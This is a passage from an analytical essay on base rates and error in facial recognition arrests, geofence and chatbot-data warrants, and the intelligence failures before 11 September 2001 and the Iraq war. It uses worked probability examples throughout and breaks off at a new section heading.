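A facial recognition search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software finds the face, and a neural network turns it into a template, a list of usually several hundred numbers. The network's developers trained it on many pictures of the same people, so that photographs of one person produce more similar lists than photographs of different people.

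The police or another agency have already made a database of templates from photographs of known people, such as arrest or driving licence photographs. The software compares the probe's template with each of these and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns either all the faces above a chosen score or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, in order. A human examiner decides whether any candidate resembles the probe closely enough to pass to a detective.

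A similarity score measures how alike two templates are, not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. An innocent lookalike can score very highly. The probability of a correct match also depends on how many people are in the database and whether the culprit is one of them. If the software always returns a fixed number of faces, it will rank someone first even when the culprit isn't in the database.

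### One culprit among a million faces

Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 faces, at most one of them the culprit's, and the software wrongly matches a photo of the culprit to one innocent person in 100,000. A search then returns about ten innocent people on average. Suppose also that the software finds the culprit 90% of the time if they are in the database. If they are certain to be in it, about 8% of the candidates are correct (0.9 out of 10.9 on average). If there is only an even chance that they are in it, the figure is about 4%.

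| | False candidates expected | Share of candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit is in the database | 10 | 8% |
| Even chance that the culprit is in it | 10 | 4% |
| Culprit is not in it | 10 | 0% |
| Culprit is in it, and police rule out everyone who was elsewhere | 0.1 | 90% |

The last row assumes that only one in 100 innocent people in the database could have been in the area at the time. Checking the candidates' locations would then rule out nearly all the false matches.

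Knowing that a crime occurred therefore does little to solve the base-rate problem. Unlike the 20 people at the crime scene in the earlier example, the people in a database may live a thousand miles away, so detectives have to check whether each candidate could have been at the scene at the time of the crime.

Police can reduce the number of false candidates by requiring a higher score. If the higher cut-off wrongly matched only one innocent person in 10 million, a search would produce 0.1 false candidates on average. But a higher cut-off misses more culprits, especially when the probe is blurred. A bigger database, such as 10 million driving licences, would be more likely to include the culprit, but searching it at the original cut-off would produce about 100 false candidates.

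### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police later arrested Robert Williams for the theft, in the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that represented Williams, describes how it happened in *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

Detroit police sent a still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, who compared it with the state's driving licence photographs. The software returned an expired licence photograph of Williams as a possible match. The ACLU's *The Computer Got it Wrong* describes the still as blurry and dark, with the face turned away from the camera and barely visible, and says the department's own standards ruled out searching with such an image.

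Police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who worked for Shinola. The contractor had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same video. The contractor picked Williams, and a detective requested an arrest warrant without including the probe image or telling the magistrate how poor its quality was.

In January 2020, more than a year after the theft, police arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for 30 hours in a crowded, dirty cell. Prosecutors later dropped the case on their own initiative, and Good Morning America quoted one as saying that this did not make up for the time Williams had spent in jail. Detroit paid him $300,000 in 2024 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) but did not admit liability. Most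 of the detail comes from Williams's lawyers, but according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), officers later admitted that the computer had got it wrong.

The poor image produced a bad lead, and the line-up made it look much better than it was. Police normally find the suspect in a line-up by other means, such as a fingerprint or a tip, so an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the other five people do. But facial recognition picks out whoever looks most like the culprit. As the ACLU points out, that person is likely to resemble the culprit more closely than the others in the line-up, so a witness may well choose them even if they are innocent.

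Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose one of the candidates from the search above has an 8% chance of being the culprit, and a witness would pick the real culprit nine times in ten. In a fair line-up, a witness who is guessing picks an innocent suspect about one time in six, so being picked raises the probability of guilt from 8% to about 32%. If the suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick eight times in ten even if he were innocent, being picked raises it only to about 9%. In Williams's case, the contractor had seen only the video, so the choice amounted to a second comparison with the same bad picture.

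### Angela Lipps and the forged card

The case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, went wrong even earlier, because police searched for the wrong face. A woman had used a fake identity card in thefts from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photograph on the card through their own facial recognition software and got Lipps's name. Fargo detectives received the result and wrongly assumed that the West Fargo police had also searched with the security camera pictures.

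Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, explained the mistake at a press conference in March 2026 (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He pointed out that the photograph on a fake card doesn't have to show the person carrying it. Even perfect software could therefore only have identified the person pictured on the card. According to Lipps's legal complaint, she differed from the woman on camera in build, facial features and tattoos.

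She was arrested in July 2025 while looking after a neighbour's children. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports, based on the complaint, that she was held in a Tennessee jail for several months and then in North Dakota on a $100,000 bond she could not pay. Part of the delay in Tennessee was because the authorities there were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case.

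Her lawyer eventually cleared her with ordinary bank records, which showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. These records already existed when the detective asked for the warrant. KQ2 reports that prosecutors told the Fargo detective about this evidence on 12 December, that they and the judge agreed to drop the charges on 23 December, and that Lipps left jail the next day. By then she had spent more than five months in custody and, according to the complaint, had lost her home and her car.

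West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but charged no one in their own case because they judged the evidence insufficient. That suggests the result was usable if police treated it only as a lead. Lipps is now suing Fargo for $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, so no court has yet decided who was legally at fault.

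### How often it goes wrong

The ACLU's Yu and Wessler list 14 people in the United States whom police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after false face matches. Their list, online by April 2026, runs from a New Jersey case in 2019 to a Florida case in August 2025. At least seven of the arrests followed a line-up tainted by a face match. Many of the 14 visibly differed from the suspect in the picture. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

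The fourteenth person on the list, Kimberlee Williams, lived in Oklahoma and spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her, so they didn't know there was a facial recognition match and could not have weighed it properly.

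The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, including that of Christopher Gatlin, who was jailed for 17 months for an assault he did not commit. The ACLU's list is longer but still omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque.

All these figures are minimums. A 2024 Washington Post investigation, as summarized in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after face matches. Many never learned of the match, and so couldn't challenge it, because police seldom disclose the searches. This secrecy also makes it impossible to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many of those arrested were guilty or how many searches led to no arrest.

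Secrecy also hides successes, but some are on record. In 2018 police in Annapolis, Maryland, arrested a man at a newspaper office where a gunman had just killed five people. The man would not cooperate, so they searched a state database with his photograph and learned who he was. He later pleaded guilty. This was close to an ideal use of the technology. The police had taken a clear photograph themselves, and they needed only his name because finding him at the scene had already tied him to the shooting.

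Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that most facial recognition algorithms have shown bias in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the top-ranked ones show very small differences between demographic groups in the latest results. This progress matters because most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. Suppose a database contains 500,000 people from each of two groups, and the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 people from the first and one in 10,000 from the second. A search would produce about five false candidates from the first group and 50 from the second. Equal error rates would remove that gap, but in a database of arrest photographs, a group that police arrest more often would still supply more of the false candidates.

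But a good test result is weak evidence that a particular arrest was correct. A police force may use older software, a darker picture or a much larger database than the test did. Better software would not have helped Lipps, because the detectives misunderstood which picture had produced the match.

### The rules police adopted

Detroit accepted the most detailed rules as part of its settlement with Williams. They appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce them until June 2028. Several correspond closely to the mistakes in his case:

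- Police may search only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home invasion. Shoplifting no longer qualifies.
- An examiner must assess the probe image first and reject it if the quality is unsuitable. A second examiner and a supervisor must then agree with any match.
- Detectives need independent, reliable evidence before they can put a matched person in a line-up, and they can't arrest anyone on a match and a line-up alone.
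- Any request for a warrant must include a report that shows the original probe image, lists its defects and gives the date of the matching photograph. The report also warns that every result is false if the culprit is not in the database.

Detroit also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed its face searches from 2017 to 2023. Officers who break the facial recognition rules can be fired. Searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), though that summary is AI-generated. Fewer searches should mean fewer false matches, but the drop doesn't show how many crimes went unsolved as a result.

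The rules let officers use facial recognition in serious investigations of past crimes, but not for "predictive analysis", which the rules define as using data to forecast future outcomes. They also ban searches of live video, which EU law restricts more tightly than searches of recordings. The ban on prediction is easy to defend without a general principle about prevention, because a person's face is not evidence of what they will do.

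The limit to certain crimes is harder to defend. Suppose an unidentified man posts a picture of himself with a gun and promises to attack a school tomorrow. Police could search for him the same way they would search for a robber, and his post would give them a real act to investigate. Yet the directive's wording seems to rule out the search because he has not committed any of the listed crimes. He is a better candidate for a search than most robbers, since finding him in time could save lives. A rule based on the seriousness of the threat and the strength of the evidence would let police look for him and still keep them from scanning crowds for future criminals.

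Yu and Wessler note that Indiana has put a protection like Detroit's into state law, and that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition altogether. In Fargo, Zibolski ordered training for investigators and temporarily barred them from using other departments' face searches.

A written policy may not be enough to prevent wrongful arrests. In the Kentucky case, the complaint says the police department's policy treated face matches only as leads, but the detective relied on one without properly verifying who Osorio was. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The detective denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit and said the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge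 Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). Meredith also saw good reason to think that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Detroit's requirement to attach the report is therefore valuable, because it gives someone outside the investigation a chance to notice a weak match.

### Asking for every phone near a robbery

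A geofence warrant orders a company to hand over data about every device that was in a certain area at a certain time. The search starts with the time and place of the crime, whereas in a face search they are used only later. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which began when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 on 20 May 2019. Witnesses and video showed that he had approached from behind a nearby church and seemed to be talking on a mobile phone, but the police could find out nothing more.

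On 14 June they obtained a warrant for data from Google's Location History, a service that recorded where a user's phone was about every two minutes. The area was a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, or about seven hectares. The warrant set out three stages:

| Stage | What Google disclosed | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anonymised locations of every phone in the circle, from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after | 19 |
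| 2 | Anonymised locations inside and outside the circle over two hours, for a shorter list | 9 |
| 3 | Names and other identifying details, for a still shorter list | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. After further police work, a grand jury charged him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes him as a bank robber whom police identified through the warrant, so this search found the right man.

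It did so partly because the pool was small. With one robber among 19 users, the base rate was about 5%, almost the same as in the example of 20 people at a crime scene. The police also had facts to compare with the data, such as where the robber had come from and when he had left. At each stage they learned more about fewer people, so only three of the 19 users faced the most serious intrusion. Still, all 19 would have been innocent if the robber had left his phone at home. Even with his phone in the data, police obtained the names and two hours of the movements of at least two people who were not the robber.

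Chatrie asked the courts to exclude the evidence under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. They disagreed about almost everything:

- The district court thought the warrant plainly violated his rights, but allowed the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.
- A divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, concluded that there had been no search at all, because Chatrie had voluntarily shared two hours of location data with Google.
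- The full Fourth Circuit then split evenly on that question and upheld the result in a single sentence.
- On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by 6 to 3 that the police had carried out a search, because people can reasonably expect their phone's location to stay private.

The government argued that a couple of hours of data was too little to count. The majority disagreed, reasoning that even a short record can reveal someone's religion, politics or relationships. It also noted that Location History was much more precise than the phone-mast records the Court had protected in an earlier case, placing a phone within about 20 metres and recording an average of 720 positions a day, compared with 101 for the phone-mast records. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

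Under the ruling, police can still carry out geofence searches if they have a valid warrant. The majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in this case met the constitution's requirements of probable cause and particularity, according to Paul, Weiss, a law firm. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) notes that the case has gone back to the appeals court for that purpose. Even if Chatrie wins there, the good-faith exception might still let prosecutors use the evidence.

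Probable cause is the difficult part. The police had good reason to think that Google's data contained evidence of the robbery, but before they saw it they had no reason to suspect any particular one of the 19 users. Someone who thinks good reason to expect evidence is enough will accept a warrant that covers a small area and a short time. Others think the police need grounds against each person they search, and they will reject nearly all such warrants, because police use them to find a suspect. A court could reasonably combine these positions by allowing the anonymous stages if police have grounds for searching the area, and requiring grounds against an individual before they learn a name.

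Investigations of this kind also depend on a company having recorded everyone's movements before any crime took place. The Supreme Court stressed that such records let the police retrace people's past movements and that they cover everybody, not only people under investigation. The recording therefore burdens millions of people before a crime, even if the search seems to burden only a few suspects afterwards, and an agency could search the same records to make forecasts. Google made much of this searching impossible before the court ruled. It stopped storing Android users' location history after receiving many warrants, as *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) recounts.

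### Identifying someone from their prompts

Investigators have begun to ask AI companies for similar help. In 2025, court records revealed the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and described some prompts and replies. The government did not know the administrator's name, so it asked OpenAI who had entered those prompts.

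Gizmodo noted that the prompts seemed to have nothing to do with the crimes. They were useful because they were so specific. Pfefferkorn, who is generally critical of such searches, thought this one was properly limited because it covered only an account that had entered a particular prompt and received two long, distinctive replies. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect. The spreadsheet's contents are not public, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the arrest.

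A vaguer request could cover far more people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If one in 100,000 had asked how to disable a certain kind of alarm, a warrant for everyone who had asked would cover about 8,000 people, and the burglar might not be among them. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant for everyone who searched for a street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

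OpenAI (2025) requires law enforcement requests to include enough information to identify the account unambiguously. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude the alarm request and allow the one in Maine. Pfefferkorn asks how the company will apply it when a prompt matches several accounts, and whether it would go to court over prompts about lawful protest. Police can also request the prompts of someone they have already identified. Stanford CIS (2026) reports that the FBI used a warrant to request a suspect's conversations with the chatbot Grok from xAI. Such a warrant exposes the suspect's private conversations but not those of unrelated people.

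### Whether anyone checks the alibi

An innocent person suspected of a known crime has a specific claim to disprove. Lipps had her bank records, Kimberlee Williams had social media posts tagged with her location in Oklahoma, and Osorio could show that he had not been at the bank. No such record could have disproved a forecast that Lipps would rob a bank. This is a reason to demand more evidence before acting on a forecast than before following up a lead.

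But the protection works only when someone checks. Before requesting a warrant, the detectives in these cases could easily have asked where the suspects had been. Instead, the suspects had to prove their innocence, in two cases from jail and after losing months. Under the threshold formula, an 8% chance of guilt can easily justify a phone call to a bank, but not an arrest.

Alibis also get weaker with time. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams about a year and a half after the frauds, and few people could say where they were on an ordinary afternoon that long ago. Someone who pays in cash and rarely uses a phone may have no record of where they were. Proof of being in another state may not help if the crime was committed online.

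An AI system that helps with investigations could make these checks harder to skip. It could refuse to pass on a name without the probe image and its source, and ask where the candidate was at the time of the crime before helping to draft a warrant. It could also search for evidence against the match as thoroughly as for evidence that supports it. The system could still produce leads quickly, and the checks would do little to help a guilty suspect, since checking where the person was should not rule out a true match.

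## Missed and mistaken warnings: 11 September 2001 and Iraq's weapons

Intelligence analysts trying to prevent an attack may not know the target, the date or the attackers, whereas a detective checking an alibi knows which crime to ask about. Analysts can miss a real threat (a false negative) or warn of one that doesn't exist (a false positive). In 2001 American agencies had information about two of the men who would help hijack airliners on 11 September but didn't find them in time, and the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. In October 2002 the agencies made the opposite error when they judged that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. That judgement became a main argument for invading Iraq in 2003, but searchers later found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

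### Two hijackers who used their real names

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, both members of al-Qaeda, arrived in the United States in January 2000. The CIA had just followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and knew that he had an American visa. But it lost track of him in Bangkok and didn't put him on the State Department's watchlist for suspected terrorists. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, officials then missed several chances to find the two men.

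| Date | What officials learned | Why they didn't find the men |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | A cable reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | The CIA officer on the case had moved to other work, and nobody who opened the cable acted on it |
| January 2001 | An informant recognised a leader of the attack on the USS *Cole*, a warship al-Qaeda had bombed in Yemen, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur | The CIA neither resumed its search nor told the FBI |
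| May 2001 | A CIA official reread the cables about the visa and the flight | He was worried about attacks in South-East Asia |
| 11 June 2001 | A CIA analyst who knew about the visa met the FBI agents investigating the *Cole* attack | The agents didn't ask what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it |
| Late August 2001 | An FBI analyst found the old cable, learned that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on 4 July, and got both men onto the watchlist | The FBI marked the search "Routine", which gave its New York office 30 days |

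The New York office gave the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel listed on Mihdhar's entry form. On 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

A more experienced agent from the *Cole* case had asked to join the search. An analyst at headquarters told him he couldn't, because he was a criminal investigator and the search was an intelligence matter. The FBI kept the two kinds of work apart under rules known as "the wall", which were meant to stop prosecutors from using the looser standards for intelligence surveillance to gather evidence. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. The FBI wanted Mihdhar because of his possible connection to the *Cole* bombing, so the agent could have looked for him under the existing criminal case.

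The best lead for preventing the next attack therefore came from the investigation of an earlier one, and the FBI excluded people who knew that investigation well. The wall had a legitimate purpose, but few people knew exactly what it prohibited. AI systems with one set of rules for prevention and another for investigation could have the same problem, since a search for a bomber often serves both purposes.

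The two men were using their real names, so the commission thought the FBI might have found them with more resources and a different approach, though it would also have needed luck. Some FBI witnesses said that even if agents had found Mihdhar, they could only have followed him onto the plane. The commission disagreed, because the government could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, neither of which required anyone to forecast a hijacking.

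### A memo about flight schools

The Phoenix memo, a more famous warning, would have been less useful. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and to colleagues in New York that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He had noticed how many people of interest to investigators were studying aviation in Arizona. He recommended that the FBI list the country's flight schools, build contacts with them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek authority to obtain visa information on applicants. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before 11 September, and the New York office took no action on it.

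The agent worried mainly about someone planting a bomb on an aircraft, not about suicide pilots. The 9/11 Commission did not think that acting promptly on his recommendations would have uncovered the plot. Doing so would have produced a long list of mostly harmless students, and the US aviation authority said that summer that it was not unusual for people from the Middle East to train in the United States. But the memo might have made the FBI take its next case more seriously.

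That case began on 15 August, when agents in Minneapolis started to investigate Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. He could not plausibly explain the $32,000 he had in the bank. The agents suspected a hijacking plan, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but the law required evidence that he was working for a foreign power for the intelligence warrant they sought, and headquarters thought they had too little.

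Agents could have got the missing evidence from Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who was cooperating with American investigators. After the attacks, he recognised Moussaoui as someone he had seen in the Afghan training camps. If agents had asked him in August, they would probably have got their warrant without anyone lowering the legal standard, and asking would have placed almost no burden on Moussaoui.

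### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why such clues look clearer later. She distinguished signals, which point to what an enemy is about to do, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", she wrote, in a passage quoted in the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*. In 1941 American officials had evidence of possible Japanese moves against several targets. History News Network notes that Japan attacked Hawaii, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, but not Siberia or Panama. An investigator could dismiss the information about Panama as noise only after the attacks.

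Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists numbered in the tens of thousands and probably the hundreds of thousands. In the summer of 2001, threat reports mentioned Israel, Saudi Arabia, Yemen, Rome and a summit in Genoa. In June the United States put its troops in six countries on the highest alert and closed its embassy in Yemen. Officials especially feared an attack on 4 July, but none came. On 6 August the president received a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item on bin Laden or al-Qaeda in his daily briefings that year, and the first devoted to an attack inside the country. Even with hindsight, the commission could not say for certain whether that summer's threat reports concerned the plot that succeeded.

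The quiet 4 July is also hard to interpret. Foreign governments had detained several terrorist operatives and may have prevented attacks on two or three American embassies. If so, some of the warnings that looked like false alarms were correct, but acting on them removed the evidence that would have shown it. An analyst who predicts an attack that the enemy then cancels will look wrong. Police have a similar problem, because they cannot prove that someone they detained would have committed a crime.

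### How the agencies got Iraq wrong

US intelligence agencies set out their views on Iraq's weapons in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment for the government's leaders. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb later found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements (WMD Commission (2005)). The commission's *Case Study* traces the errors to a few pieces of weak evidence.

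| Judgement in 2002 | Main evidence | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme (moderate confidence) | Aluminium tubes that could serve in centrifuges for enriching uranium | Parts for ordinary rockets |
| Iraq had biological weapons, including mobile factories (high confidence) | An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball | A fabrication |
| Iraq had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, much of it added in the past year | Gaps in Iraq's accounts, and satellite pictures of activity at ammunition depots | Ordinary maintenance and transport, in the case of the pictures |

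The mistake about the tubes was easy to avoid. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those that Iraq had used in 81-millimetre rockets and declared to inspectors in 1996. Yet the US Army's experts on conventional weapons advised that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets, and their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

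Curveball's claims reached Washington through a foreign intelligence service that would not let American officials question him. He provided about 100 reports on mobile factories. Three other sources provided one each, and an American agency had already issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator. Satellite pictures showed a wall across a route that Curveball said the factories' trailers used, but analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure put up to deceive them. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the foreign service warned in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be making things up. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, tried to remove questionable claims from his February 2003 speech to the United Nations, but nobody told him of the doubts about Curveball.

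The agencies partly created the apparent increase in chemical weapons activity. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, and analysts who didn't know this took the additional activity in the pictures for new activity on the ground. Much of the increase may have come from the extra pictures, in the way that extra police patrols can make one neighbourhood look more criminal than another.

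### When finding nothing counts as evidence

The analysts had good reason to be suspicious. After the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought. Iraq had also used chemical weapons, hidden programmes from inspectors and obstructed their work. The WMD Commission considered it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had such weapons. It objected that analysts came to demand proof that Iraq did not have them, and explained away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. In one memorandum, the CIA argued that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors for the mobile factories "indicate they are well hidden".

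That inference runs the wrong way. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the factories exist, and that a search would miss them 30% of the time if they did. An empty search then lowers the probability to about 55%:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.55.

If a second, independent search also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 26%. If Iraq hid weapons so well that a search would miss them nine times in ten, one empty search would lower the probability only to 78%. An empty search could raise the probability only if searchers were more likely to find nothing when Iraq had weapons than when it had none.

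The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, disagreed and thought the tubes were for rockets. The Department of Energy still accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme because of other evidence, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA reached the same conclusion but would not have done so without the tubes. The estimate counted the CIA and the Department of Energy among the "most agencies" that agreed, although each rejected or gave little weight to a main part of the other's evidence. A reader could easily have missed that the two agencies relied on different, weak arguments, and thought the case was strong.

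The most important dissent would have been an analysis of whether Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, might have destroyed his weapons, but the agencies did not produce one in 12 years. Such an analysis might not have reached the right answer, since only a handful of people knew what he had decided, and his own generals were surprised to learn in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. But it would at least have made policymakers aware of the possibility.

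The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments. But it said it had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence (SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). It urged policymakers to question analysts harder, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that nobody could tell whether the agencies needed more pushing or had already had too much from the White House. That is a fair criticism of the recommendation, but it doesn't affect the evidence about the tubes or Curveball.

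### Are such failures unavoidable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that many intelligence errors come from dilemmas that no reform can remove. Reforms such as worst-case analysis, devil's advocates and more centralised organisations either take up too much of leaders' time or create new problems while solving old ones. For example, an agency that assumes the worst will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Betts also thought that major failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates.

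The error about Iraq fits the argument about dilemmas well. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 and, determined not to be fooled again, overestimated them in 2002. American troops were about to face whatever weapons Iraq had, and some analysts also leaned towards worst-case analysis without saying so in the estimate. In the same period Vice President Dick Cheney was arguing for the "one per cent doctrine", which treats a small chance of catastrophe as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

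The remedies for the two failures also conflict. After 11 September, critics told the agencies to share more and connect scattered information. But the WMD Commission observed that the problem with Iraq was that most analysts already agreed. Allied intelligence services had shared reports without naming their sources, so several services could rely on the same informant and appear to confirm each other.

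Still, many of the mistakes involved no dilemma. Lowering the threshold for acting is different from improving the evidence. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 threat reports a year, ten of which concern real plots.

| Policy | Reports followed up | Real plots among them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| Lower threshold | 4,000 | 9 | 3,991 |
| Original number of follow-ups, better evidence | 500 | 8 | 492 |

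Lowering the threshold finds four more plots but adds 3,496 false alarms, which is the kind of trade-off Betts had in mind. Better evidence finds three more plots and slightly reduces false alarms. Showing Ressam a photograph of Moussaoui would have improved the evidence in this way, and so would looking up the measurements of an Italian rocket. Betts was right that no agency can eliminate both kinds of error, but these two agencies' failures do not show that they could have reduced one only by increasing the other.

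His claim about leaders fits less well. President George W. Bush received general warnings, but nobody told him about Mihdhar, so he could not have dismissed that warning. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone above the deputy chief of a section at FBI headquarters had discussed the search in substance. In Iraq's case, the estimates themselves were wrong, although the WMD Commission's limited remit makes it hard to judge how much leaders' expectations shaped them.

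### What hindsight does to an inquiry

Members of an inquiry have an advantage the analysts lacked, because they know what happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments that measured how such knowledge changes people's judgement. *Hindsight bias*, an online essay, describes how participants read about an unfamiliar conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group didn't know how the conflict had ended. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different outcome was the true one, and asked what they would have predicted without that knowledge.

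People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Being told that the war had ended in a stalemate without a settlement raised the figure for that outcome from 12% to 27%. The groups heard different endings to the same story, so the text could not have made all four outcomes more predictable. The effect persisted in further experiments when Fischhoff told participants to ignore the outcome, or to answer as people who had never heard it would.

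FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's famous study. A 2021 replication with 890 participants found the effect, but the other two, including one from 2025, failed. The size of the effect in Fischhoff's small groups is therefore a poor guide to how much a real inquiry will overestimate how clear old warnings were.

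Inquiries also select their evidence by its outcome, which would distort their conclusions even if their members had perfect judgement. Investigators of a missed attack collect the documents that pointed to it, but seldom the thousands of equally alarming ones that led nowhere. In the example above, they would notice the four plots that a lower threshold would have caught, but not the 3,496 extra false alarms. If they then recommended treating every report like the missed ones as urgent, the people handling those reports would be so busy that they might take longer to reach the next Mihdhar. In 2001 the FBI's head of counterterrorism wished he had 500 analysts working on bin Laden threats instead of two.

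The 9/11 Commission knew about the danger of hindsight and asked whether its insights would have meant anything to people at the time. Its account of the search for Mihdhar largely passes that test. Officials already wanted to find him, so they could have sent an experienced agent without lowering their threshold for acting. The Commission's criticism of the failure to imagine aircraft as weapons is more likely to depend on hindsight. In 1999, analysts at the US aviation authority considered a suicide hijacking but judged it unlikely, because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners. That reasoning was wrong about al-Qaeda, but it fit earlier hijackings.

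A Hoover Institution article recommends studying other surprise attacks to avoid drawing simplistic lessons from one. That helps, but it still leaves out false alarms. In a better test, reviewers would be given a mixture of old warnings, including many that came to nothing, and would choose which to follow up before learning the outcomes. An AI model would be a poor reviewer of the famous cases, because its training data almost certainly covers 11 September and it could recognise the Phoenix memo even with the date removed.

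### Searching for patterns or following links

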